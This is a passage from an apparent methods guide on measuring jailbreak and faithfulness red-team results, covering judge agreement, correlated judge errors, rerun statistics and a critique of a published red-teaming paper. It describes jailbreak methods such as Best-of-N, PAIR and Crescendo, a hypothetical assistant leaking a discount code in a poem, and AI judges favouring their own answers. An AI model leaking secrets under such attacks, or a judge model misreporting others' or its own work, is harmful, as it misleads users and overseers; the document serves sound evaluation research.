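Shared mistakes undermine an obvious remedy, which is to accept a flag only when several judges agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement on each reply with a score based on entropy:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that label the reply harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The researchers averaged the score for each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Higher agreement did not reliably mean higher accuracy, and on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

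The filter probably exaggerates this result too. One judge had already rated every reply in the sample harmful, so the sample contains many replies that look harmful to judges in general. When four judges agree about a plain refusal, they are presumably right.

Agreement was more informative in a study without such a filter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time. Its unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, but nine equally accurate judges would almost never be unanimously wrong if they were independent.

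Kohli also estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a standard formula for correlated samples. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on the main set and better on the other two.

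*A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't estimate this correlation for jailbreak judges, but Kohli's figure of 0.391 can illustrate the effect on a red-team report. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless replies. Both would flag the same harmless reply 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and about 4.5 percent of the time with Kohli's correlation. Over 100 harmless replies, the chance that both judges flag the same reply at least once is 63 percent with independent errors and 99 percent with correlated ones. Requiring two judges to agree is therefore weak protection against false failures in a long search, especially when their errors are correlated.

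Juries have done no better at grading answers in other fields. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of a jury did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings. In 82 of 83 cases where a judge called Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer.

A jury can still help if its members judge in different ways. In the bookshop example, a second language model may mistake the same invented code for a real one, but a script that enters the code at the checkout will show that it doesn't work.

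## Whether the failure happens again

The bookshop's assistant wrote the poem, and the code in it works at the checkout. The evaluator now wants to tell the shop how likely a customer is to get the same result. That depends on recurrence, which means that the failure happens again at about the reported rate when someone repeats the test. But evaluators use "repeat" for three procedures, and a failure can happen again under one but not another.

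### Three ways to repeat a test

| Procedure | What stays the same | What can vary by chance | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-judging | The input and the saved reply | The judge's verdict | Whether the judge agrees with itself |
| Rerunning | The input | The target's reply and the judge's verdict | Whether this input causes the failure again |
| Repeating the search | The goal, the target and the attack method | The inputs the attacker finds, the replies and the verdicts | Whether the method finds a failure again |

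Suppose the evaluator sends the poem request ten more times and the judge flags five of the replies. The assistant may leak the code in half of its poems, or it may write nearly the same poem each time, one so ambiguous that the judge flags it about half the time. The evaluator can tell which by having the judge assess each saved reply several times. If each reply gets the same verdict every time, the variation came from the assistant.

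Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, separated the two this way for part of a large experiment. He sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 13 and 24 percent of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five seeds. At temperature 0, where the target is supposed to always choose the most probable next word, 5 to 12 percent still did.

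Some of those changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. So the judge alone caused at least nine of the model's 81 label changes. The true number could be much higher, because at that rate of 6 percent the judge would cause about 50 changes over all 876 requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 sets of identical replies.

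Temperature 0 doesn't make a target fully repeatable either. In Larsen's experiment, Llama gave five identical replies to 73 percent of the requests and Qwen 2.5 to only 18 percent, probably because of tiny rounding differences when the hardware processes requests in batches. Hosted models vary too. For *The Great Pretender*, Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two Anthropic models 20 ordinary questions ten times each at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5 percent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5 percent of the time. The JailbreakBench note that Robey reprints calls this kind of randomness "usually negligible" for models run locally, which may be true of an overall success rate but wrong about a particular request.

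### Why findings do worse the second time

Suppose the bookshop's tester sends the assistant 1,000 different inputs, once each. Ten of them make it reveal the code every time, and the other 990 do so 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes. The tester will see about 30 leaks, ten from the reliable inputs and about 20 from the others. If the tester then reruns those 30 inputs, only ten or eleven will cause a leak again.

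Nothing about the assistant has changed. The tester chose the 30 inputs because they had just succeeded, and that choice favours inputs that were lucky. In general, if p is an input's own failure probability:

expected rerun rate of inputs that failed once = average of p² ÷ average of p

Here the failure happens again 35 percent of the time, although all 30 findings came from real leaks. False flags lower that rate further, since the judge is unlikely to make the same random mistake twice on the same input.

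The overall failure rate, however, stays about the same. If the tester reruns all 1,000 inputs, the assistant will again leak about 30 times, mostly on different inputs. A tester who reran only the 30 inputs that caused leaks and reported that the failure rate had fallen by two thirds would be mistaking a selection effect for an improvement in the model's safety.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* has the clearest published example of how often a failure happens again. The researchers took inputs that had once produced a harmful reply and resampled each one 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the text inputs worked again about 30 percent of the time on average, ranging from 15 percent for Gemini Pro to 46 percent for Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, most inputs either worked nearly every time or hardly ever did. The paper's temperature 0 figures for the six models average about 33 percent, but the caption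 gives the average as 47 percent.

Some of the original successes may have been flagged by mistake, but a prompt that really works 30 percent of the time isn't harmless, because someone who sends it ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The reruns do rule out the claim that an attacker can send any of these prompts once and expect a harmful answer.

A stable overall rate can also hide a lot of change in which cases fail. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents, ran 60 cases three times. The total number of successful attacks stayed fairly steady, and in 27 of the 30 risk categories the count varied by at most one. But the categories averaged only two cases each, so the counts had little room to vary, and equal counts don't mean that the same cases failed. The repeated runs are therefore good evidence for the reported rate but weaker evidence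 for any single finding.

### What ten reruns can show

Ten reruns without a failure may look like proof that the original finding was a fluke. They leave room for a surprisingly high failure rate. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with n clean reruns, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

upper 95 percent bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

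For ten reruns, the bound is about 26 percent. An assistant that leaks the code to one customer in four would still show no leaks in ten reruns about 6 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 299 reruns without a leak.

The evaluator should leave the original try out of this calculation. Counting it would give one failure in 11 tries, or 9 percent, but the search picked that try because it was judged a failure. If the reply really was a failure, it still shows that the rate isn't zero.

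Requiring the failure to happen in all ten reruns is just as misleading in the other direction. The table assumes that the reruns are independent and that the judge is always right.

| True failure rate | Chance of 0 failures in 10 reruns | Chance of 10 failures in 10 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 34.9% | under 0.001% |
| 26% | 4.9% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
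| 90% | under 0.001% | 34.9% |
| 99% | under 0.001% | 90.4% |

A failure that occurs half the time will pass the ten-in-ten test about once in a thousand attempts, and the test will usually reject even one that occurs 90 percent of the time. Kaur gives a published example from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, where the model went wrong in about half of its sampled replies to one of the four flagged prompts. If Anthropic had counted only prompts that failed on all five tries, it would have had about a 3 percent chance of reporting that one.

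A majority rule has a similar flaw. Larsen tested how often a single reply agrees with the most common label among all 20 replies to a request, which he calls "ground truth". For Llama 3.1 8B, it agreed 92.5 percent of the time, and he recommends at least three replies per request to reach 95 percent. That is useful for learning what the model usually does. But one request for a copyrighted passage in his experiment drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. The majority rule counts this as a refusal, though someone who asked a few times would probably have got at least part of the passage.

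That example also suggests why some labels change so readily. In Larsen's analysis of Llama, 89 percent of copyright requests fell below his threshold for stability, by far the largest share of any kind, while none of the self-harm requests did. Both the model and the judge may lack a clear standard for whether quoting a copyrighted text is harmful. When Larsen merged partial answers with either refusals or full compliance, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 25 percent to between 11 and 18 percent, averaged over the four models and all temperatures. So a vague success criterion may be the only reason a failure seems not to recur.

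It is better to report the count, such as five failures in ten reruns, along with its uncertainty. Five in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 19 to 81 percent, and 50 in 100 narrows the range to about 40 to 60 percent.

Those ranges apply to one input. Rerunning it says little about others, and Kaur describes the standard correction for results that come in clusters:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

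Here n is the total number of replies, m is the number of replies per input, and ρ is the correlation between the results of replies to the same input. If the bookshop reruns 50 inputs ten times each and ρ is 0.5, its 500 replies give about as much information about inputs in general as 91 independent replies would. Testing new inputs would then add more information than rerunning the same ones.

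### Ten verdicts in *The Great Pretender*

*The Great Pretender* opens with a jailbreak prompt that has a good reported score but works in only five of ten attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that published success rates are inflated because they rely on a single verdict. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (a branching relative of PAIR), and Crescendo (which escalates over several turns of conversation) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. As judges, they used two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

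Their measure counts a prompt as a success only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". With r₁ to r_k as the verdicts, each 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, the score for one prompt is the product:

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

The attack success rate at k is the share of prompts that score 1. Using ten verdicts instead of one lowered this rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96 to 80 percent. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

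The fall of 12 to 24 points comes from repeated judging, so it doesn't show how often the prompts would work again on the target. Monteuuis and colleagues describe asking the judge several times about a fixed prompt, but in places they also say that the target may write a new reply. Their control experiment strongly suggests that they repeated only the judging. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the success rate at ten verdicts was exactly the same as at one, in every combination. If the target had been writing new replies at any temperature above zero, some prompts would almost certainly have produced a safe reply at least once in ten tries, and the rate would have dropped. The researchers also conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire decline.

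It also doesn't show that the single-verdict rates were too high. Requiring more harmful verdicts can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, so the all-ten rate could be lower even if every reply were truly harmful. A judge that flags a real failure 95 percent of the time has only a 60 percent chance of flagging it ten times in a row. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the rejected successes were false.

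The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of how the judge's temperature affects the success rate. The introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section says that the same change "collapses" the success rate by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86 to 32 percent, occurring for Crescendo when the rule requires ten verdicts. A fall makes sense under that rule, because one this large would occur even if the judge still flagged each previously successful reply 91 percent of the time.

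The size of the experiment is uncertain too. In the discussion of random seeds, some of the variation is attributed to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", but the confidence intervals in the appendix are calculated from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. The prompts are supposed to be a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. The rates of 96, 80, 86 and 32 percent would all fit ten prompts with five seeds, where each of the 50 runs counts for 2 percentage points. With 50 runs, a rate of 80 percent has a confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 percent, compared with 79 to 81 percent for 5,000 runs. The interval should be even wider because five runs on the same prompt aren't independent.

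Evaluators should state the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts per reply, because two teams that differ on these can get very different failure rates from the same replies.

### Repeating the whole attack

To check a claim about a particular input, researchers only need to rerun that input. To check a claim about an attack method, such as "this attack breaks the model on three requests in four", they need to repeat the whole search from the start. Few do this because it is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, ran their full comparison of eight attacks only once, so they don't claim that the differences between attacks are statistically significant.

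Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did repeat the search. They wanted to know whether different safeguards fail on the same requests, but two runs of one attack would succeed on many of the same requests even without safeguards. To measure that overlap, they ran a genetic search, which combines and mutates promising prompts, three times with different seeds against an unprotected Vicuna 7B. Each run attacked the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They also had the judge score one run's replies twice to see how much of the variation came from the judging.

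They measured agreement with the phi correlation, which is 1 when two runs break exactly the same requests and 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance. If the runs break shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests:

phi = (share broken in both runs − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Re-judging the same replies gave 0.926, and repeating the attack gave 0.620. The second figure is the average for three pairs of runs, which gave 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564. Neither figure is a percentage of agreement, but a rough conversion is possible because the attack succeeded about 74 percent of the time.

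| What changes between the two sets of results | Phi | Approximate share of requests with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's verdicts | 0.926 | 97% |
| The search, the replies and the verdicts | 0.620 | 85% |
| Everything, with no connection between the runs | 0 | 62% |

At these rates, if the attack succeeds on a request in one run, it has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding on that request in the next. If it fails, it has about a 28 percent chance of succeeding in the next run, so the report's list of requests that the model resisted is less dependable than its list of successful attacks. With a weaker attack that succeeded on only 10 percent of requests, the same phi of 0.620 would mean that about a third of the successes failed the second time.

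Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that most of the variation comes from the search rather than the judge. Their figure of 0.926 slightly overstates the judge's consistency because it compares majority votes. When they sent the judge identical text in single calls, its verdict changed in 4.7 percent of pairs, even at temperature 0. The target also contributed some variation. In 700 reruns with identical prompts and greedy decoding (temperature 0), 6.3 percent of the replies differed, typically after matching for the first 448 characters. The researchers don't report how often the new wording changed the verdict.

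One of the researchers labelled 618 of the replies by hand. Using those labels instead of the judge's lowered the phi for repeated attacks only from 0.620 to 0.594, so the result doesn't depend much on this judge's mistakes. The target does affect the result, and Vicuna is an old model with weak defences. Against Llama 2, the attack succeeded too rarely for a precise estimate. Adding the third run lowered the average from 0.658 to 0.620, so an evaluator who repeats a search only once gets a rough figure.

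### What a reproduced failure proves

In a preprint from the research arm of the security firm APIsec, Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the output by up to 1/ε. Here ε is the chance that the test falsely reports a reproduced failure. The multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, reaches 1/ε only if the test always finds the failure in a capable model.

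If the bookshop initially puts the chance that the assistant can be made to leak the code at 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4. With an ε of 10 percent, a reproduced leak multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability to 71 percent. With an ε of 1 percent, it multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability to 96 percent. Neither probability measures how often the assistant leaks. Kaur warns against comparing the likelihood ratio (10 or 100 here) with the evidence from a clean benchmark, because the benchmark result concerns how often a failure happens.

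The result therefore depends on ε, which each rerun makes smaller only when the judge's errors are random. If the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the probability of two false flags in a row is 1 percent, and the probability of three is 0.1 percent.

But many errors aren't random. An assistant that never received the code may invent one every time a customer asks for a poem, and the judge may flag every invented code. Let c be the probability that an incapable target keeps giving replies of a kind that the judge always gets wrong, and let r be the probability of a random false flag otherwise. The probability of m false flags in a row is:

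ε = c + (1 − c) × r^m

With c at 8 percent and r at 2 percent, ε is 9.8 percent after one flag, 8.04 percent after two and 8.00 percent after ten. The likelihood ratio rises from about 10 to at most 12.5, because reruns remove random errors but not systematic ones.

In this example, flags on ten poems out of ten can even suggest that the judge is mistaken. Suppose that an assistant holding the real code leaks it in half of its poems. It would leak the code in all ten only 0.1 percent of the time, whereas 8 percent of assistants without the code would be falsely flagged all ten times.

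Several studies have found judges that are consistent but wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed's human labeller checked 80 replies on which the judge had given the same verdict five times and agreed with it on only 63, so about a fifth of these verdicts were in dispute. There was only one labeller, who was also one of the researchers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated tests, yet clearly favoured answers in one position. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, Qwen picked the same position about 69 percent of the time. Choosing between two answers is a different task from detecting harm, but the statistical problem is the same.

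*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that each judge had its own consistent tendency to be too harsh or too lenient, and that changing the temperature hardly affected this. In its words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise distinguishes a judge's random instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the wording of instructions and disagreement with other judges. Asking the same judge again measures only the random instability.

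To reduce c, the evaluator needs a check that doesn't share the judge's mistake, such as trying the code at the checkout. One such test is more useful than another hundred flags from the same judge.

### Failures that seldom recur

People disagree about whether the report should include a failure that hasn't happened again. For example, the assistant may have leaked the code once, but not in the 300 times the evaluator has since sent the same request.

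The case for including it is that a model choosing its words partly at random has no single answer to a request, and its rare answers are as much a part of its behavior as its common ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 would sometimes answer plain harmful requests if asked 100 times, and they suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. If so, a refusal in one test would be weak evidence of how the model will respond in a service that answers millions of messages, or to an attacker who keeps trying.

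An attacker who repeats a request can succeed within a few tries. In Larsen's experiment, 454 combinations of request and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies, and for half of these he estimates that an attacker would need about two queries or fewer. That estimate is somewhat optimistic for the attacker because it covers only combinations that had already succeeded, and 20 replies can't measure a success rate lower than 1 in 20.

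A rare failure is hard to distinguish from a rare mistake by the judge, because a target that fails 1 percent of the time produces as many flags as a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of replies. Unusual replies are also more likely to be garbled, and a judge may accept garbled text as an answer. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their extra successes reveal suppressed behaviour or come from the sampling itself, but after informally reading the replies, they think suppression plays a part. Larsen suspects that his models complied least at a temperature of 1 because their replies were less coherent.

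Developers also have a practical objection. If a failure happens 1 percent of the time, ten clean reruns after a fix are almost no evidence that the fix worked, because there was already about a 90 percent chance of ten clean reruns without it. A developer could spend weeks on a weakness without being able to tell whether the work had helped.

These objections are strong when the judge's flag is the only evidence, but much weaker when someone can confirm the saved reply independently. If the code in the poem works at the checkout and the records show that the assistant wrote it, the leak happened, even if every rerun is clean. The reruns then show only how often it happens. Monteuuis and colleagues rightly argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that succeeds by luck, but their argument concerns only how severe the failure is.

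A rare failure can be a faithful finding if the evaluator has confirmed the reply and reports it as rare. For the bookshop, the report could say that the assistant leaked the code once during the search and not at all in 300 reruns of the same request, which puts the rate for that request below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. It should also say that the version stayed the same throughout, since a silent update could explain why the leak didn't recur. If nobody can confirm the original reply and it never recurs, the evaluator should treat it as an unexplained flag and not count it as a failure.

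## A published case study checked against the four conditions

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, published by Alotaibi and colleagues in June 2026, measures how faithful language models' answers are to a source text. This section checks whether the paper's findings are faithful to the models it tested. The paper is well suited to this check because it reports each judge's results separately.

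### How the test works

The English experiment uses 500 passages from SQuAD, a public set of texts with questions and answers. Each of eight attacker models writes three questions about every passage. A "challenging" question needs close reading, an "easy-yet-exploitative" question asks for a simple fact, and an "exploitative" question contains a false premise. Two targets, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, each answer all 12,000 questions once, with the passage provided.

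The paper follows one passage through these steps. SQuAD's passage about the Normans traces them to raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway. An attacker might ask how the Normans' Mediterranean origins in southern France influenced their architecture. The target gets the passage and the question, but no warning of the trap. It accepts the false premise if it replies that the Normans' southern roots gave their churches a Mediterranean look, and avoids the trap if it replies that the passage describes their ancestors as Norse.

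Three judges (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 2 27B) then compare the reply with the passage and label the reply faithful or unfaithful. The reply is flagged if at least two judges label it unfaithful under majority voting, or if all three do under unanimous voting.

This design avoids two of the problems with long attack searches. The attacker doesn't receive the replies or the verdicts, so it can't learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. Each question gets only one reply, so false positives don't accumulate over hundreds of tries. The attack success rate also has a clear denominator, since it is the share of replies that the jury flags.

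| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 3.85% | 3.35% |
| Easy-yet-exploitative | 5.10% | 5.08% |
| Exploitative (false premise) | 7.60% | 7.90% |

The abstract mistakenly gives 7.9 percent as the increase in success rate from exploitative questions. That figure is the success rate itself. The increase over challenging questions is 3.75 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.55 for the larger.

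### Origin

The English experiment does fairly well on origin. Llama 3.1 is an open model, so a provider can't silently change the weights of a downloaded copy. The researchers also say their public repository contains the prompts and generation settings. Some model names in the Arabic experiments are too vague without exact versions. "Claude-3.5" could mean several models, and so could "ALLaM", since the paper describes four ALLaM models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

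A more serious problem is that the paper attributes some results to the wrong model. In the summarization experiment, six models each summarized 100 Arabic articles, and five judges assessed every summary. The researchers then repeated the test with a 50-word limit. They name Jais-70B as the least faithful model, at 15.67 percent without the limit and 18.2 percent with it, but those are the rates at which Jais-70B flagged summaries as a judge, and other models wrote nearly all of those summaries. The judges flagged Jais-70B's own summaries at a rate of 6.8 percent, slightly below the average of 7.2 percent, and GPT-4o's at the highest rate, 10.6 percent. Jais-70B didn't write any summaries under the word limit.

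The mistake affects the paper's conclusions. Alotaibi and colleagues cite a 15-fold difference between Jais-70B and ALLaM as evidence that architecture and training determine faithfulness. The correct figures are 6.8 and 1.2 percent, less than a sixfold difference. They also argue that the word limit must do more than shorten the text because Jais-70B became less faithful under it, but the experiment did not show that decline.

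The discussion of the English results contains a similar error. It gives Llama 3.1 70B a vulnerability of 2.93 percent and Command R a vulnerability of 5.40 percent, but these are the two models' success rates as attackers against Llama 3.1 70B. Command R was never a target in English. Stating each model's role beside its figure would correct these errors without a new experiment.

### Criterion

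The eight models that wrote the questions also judged the replies. The table gives the share of replies that each judge, and the three-member jury, called unfaithful.

| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B as target | Llama 3.1 70B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.55% | 5.53% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 5.33% | 5.39% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.52% | 7.23% |
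| Qwen2 7B | 8.81% | 9.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.38% | 10.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.88% | 18.72% |
| Jury, majority vote | 5.52% | 5.44% |
| Jury, unanimous vote | 1.93% | 2.21% |

The target model Llama 3.1 70B wrote 12,000 replies. As judges, Command R flagged about 18 of them as failures and Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 2,250, so the choice of judge can change this target's failure rate more than 100-fold. Under any single judge, the targets' failure rates differ by less than 3 percentage points.

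The case for trusting the jury is that it agrees with GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a reference judge. They report an accuracy above 93 percent for majority voting, but an F1 score of only 0.325, calculated as:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

As in the earlier example of 1,000 replies, failures are so rare that a judge can be highly accurate without catching any of them.

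Alotaibi and colleagues don't give the precision of majority voting, but their other figures set a limit on it. The jury flagged about 55 of every 1,000 replies. If its accuracy was exactly 93 percent, an F1 of 0.325 implies roughly these counts:

| | GPT-4o: unfaithful | GPT-4o: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Jury flags the reply** | 17 | 38 |
| **Jury passes the reply** | 32 | 913 |

GPT-4o would then confirm about 31 percent of the flags. Given the same F1 and flag rate, any higher accuracy would imply a lower precision. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with GPT-4o on 951 replies, compared with the jury's 930. Never flagging gives higher agreement than any judge whose precision is below half, because such a judge makes more false flags than true ones. The calculation assumes that the researchers measured accuracy, F1 and the flag rate on the same mix of replies.

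The jury flags 55 replies and GPT-4o would flag 49, so the false flags and missed failures nearly cancel out, as they do for the JailbreakBench judge in Mu's comparison. If GPT-4o's judgments are reliable, the overall rate could be about right, even though GPT-4o rates most of the flagged replies as faithful.

Unanimous voting had a precision of 0.524 and a recall of 0.172. GPT-4o disagreed nearly half the time when all three judges called a reply unfaithful, and the jury missed about five in six of the replies that GPT-4o called unfaithful. Kohli found that agreement helps less than it seems to when judges make the same mistakes.

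An unconfirmed flag may still be correct, because GPT-4o makes mistakes too. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared automated judges with human labels on four sets of summaries. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so that guessing scores 50 percent. With the best of their instructions, GPT-4o averaged 77.4 percent. Checking summaries isn't the same as checking answers to trick questions, but this score suggests that GPT-4o isn't reliable enough to settle disputes.

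The choice of judges weakens the check further. Alotaibi and colleagues picked the three judges that agreed best with ChatGPT, then validated them against GPT-4o. Both models come from OpenAI, so judges chosen for agreeing with one would probably agree with the other, whether or not either was right.

One author looked through about 100 outputs from each experimental setting, without a protocol or an agreement statistic, and the researchers rightly make no claim about reliability on that basis. This kind of check can catch a broken pipeline, such as one that pairs replies with the wrong passages. It can't measure precision, because 100 randomly chosen English replies would include only five or six flags.

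A fairly small test would settle the matter. Two people who can't see the jury's verdicts could label 250 randomly chosen flagged replies, which would measure the jury's precision to within about 6 percentage points. They would also need to label some of the replies that the jury passed, to find out what it misses.

They would first need a rule for borderline replies. Suppose the target answers the Normans question by saying that Norman churches have round arches and thick walls, which is true but not mentioned in the passage, and leaves the false premise uncorrected. The paper defines unfaithfulness in one place as contradicting or fabricating information, and in another as also including unsupported claims, so the reply is faithful only under the first definition. One of the human-labelled datasets that Tamber and colleagues used has a separate category, "benign", for content absent from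 the source but supported by general knowledge. The reply would fail for another reason under the scoring instructions in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which require a model to identify the false premise explicitly.

### Judges that mark their own answers

Llama 3.1 70B is a target, an attacker and a juror in the same experiment. The researchers describe the roles as independent, and they did control what information passes between them. But the same model will have the same blind spots in all three.

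In the table of judges, each Llama 3.1 model flagged its own replies less often than the other's, which fits this concern. The 8B model flagged 15.88 percent of its own replies and 18.72 percent of the 70B model's. The 70B model flagged 10.55 percent of its own and 12.38 percent of the 8B model's. A difference in quality between the targets can't explain both results, because the two judges rank the targets in opposite order.

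Alotaibi and colleagues write that the 70B model had "comparable or higher unfaithfulness rates" than the 8B model, citing rates of 18.72 and 15.88 percent. Both figures come from a single judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which was judging its own answers for one of them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the order reverses. The larger model's rate is higher under five of the eight judges and lower under three, and the majority-vote rates are almost equal at 5.44 and 5.52 percent. These results support "comparable" but not "higher". The researchers do call the evidence suggestive and note that it covers only one model family.

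The summarization results contain a similar case. Three judges that wrote neither set of summaries (Llama 3.1 70B, ALLaM and Claude) flagged Jais-70B's summaries 26 times in total and GPT-4o's 23 times. Jais-70B flagged five of its own and 30 of GPT-4o's.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this self-preference more directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had models give yes-or-no verdicts on requirements that a program could check, then compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures and those of unrelated models. On programming tasks, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own failures 1.34 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. On an instruction-following test, a vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

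Self-preference varies a lot by task, though. On medical conversations, where the reference was a vote among models, Pombal and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with itself than with others. The pattern in the case study could also come from repeated error rather than favouritism, since a model that misreads a passage when it answers may misread it again when it judges. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer wouldn't help much in either case. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8 percent of the judges' preference for their own work.

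The effect on the jury's overall rate may be small, because Llama 3.1 70B flagged more replies than either of the other two jurors, even when judging its own. Alotaibi and colleagues could check this without querying any model again, by replacing Llama's votes with Phi-3.5-MoE's existing votes and recounting the majority.

The case study would need targets from more than one family to separate a judge's leniency towards models from its own family from its general strictness. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed design that treats the judge's family as an experimental factor. Adding a Qwen and a Gemma model as English targets would allow the same comparison here.

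### Recurrence

Alotaibi and colleagues do not report rerunning any flagged question. Each finding therefore rests on a single answer, and some of the flagged questions would probably get a faithful answer if asked again. The majority vote produced about 1,300 flags in the English experiment. Rerunning each of those questions ten times would take about 13,000 queries, roughly half as many as the original experiment.

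The rates for whole groups of questions have better support. Each rate in the table of question types comes from 4,000 replies to questions from eight attackers, and false-premise questions did worst on both targets. Another run would probably show the same order.

The paper's significance test makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The test compares the three question types using 64,000 sets of results, but 500 passages, eight attackers and two targets give only 8,000 sets. The larger number matches 8,000 sets multiplied by eight judges, which would mean the test counted eight verdicts on the same reply as separate evidence. Even if all eight attackers' questions about a passage always had the same outcome, so that each rate were based on only 500 independent results, the gap between false-premise and challenging questions would still be more than twice its standard error for each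 target.

Recurrence is less certain in the experiment on harmful content, which used 73 prompts in each of two categories and GPT-4o as the only judge. Llama 3 8B gave no harmful instructions in 73 tries, and the paper's table correctly gives an upper limit of 5 percent. The text nevertheless cites the result as evidence that better architecture can make a small model safer. More replies to each prompt and a second judge would test the zero more thoroughly, but they wouldn't show that architecture caused it.

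### Attribution

The paper attributes the high rate for false-premise questions to "vulnerability to deep reasoning requirements", but the challenging questions, the ones meant to require deep comprehension, had the lowest rate. A more natural reading is that the targets sometimes go along with what the user appears to believe.

Errors by the judges could also explain part of the gap. A reply that corrects a false premise usually has to mention it, and a judge might mistake the correction for agreement. By the earlier calculation, GPT-4o would reject about 38 flags per 1,000 replies. The gap between question types is about 38 to 46 per 1,000, so the possible errors are about as large as the gap itself. Human labels for a few hundred replies to each type of question would show whether the judges err more often on one type.

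The success rate also depended on the attacker. Against Llama 3.1 70B, questions by Phi-3.5-mini succeeded 13 percent of the time and questions by Llama 3.1 8B only 1.67 percent. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, may be good at finding weaknesses, or it may write muddled questions that the passage can't answer. If the questions are muddled, some of the failures would result as much from the questions as from the target. To find out, people could read a sample of each attacker's questions, without the replies, and mark which ones the passage can answer and which contain a false premise.

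The claim about the word limit has a different weakness. Alotaibi and colleagues report that limiting summaries to 50 words reduced unfaithfulness by about 30 percent, from 7.20 to 5.04 percent. These rates are averages over the five judges' separate verdicts, with no majority vote. The table shows the number of flags for the five models that wrote summaries under both conditions, with 500 summaries per condition.

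| Judge | Flags without a limit | Flags with a 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 11 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
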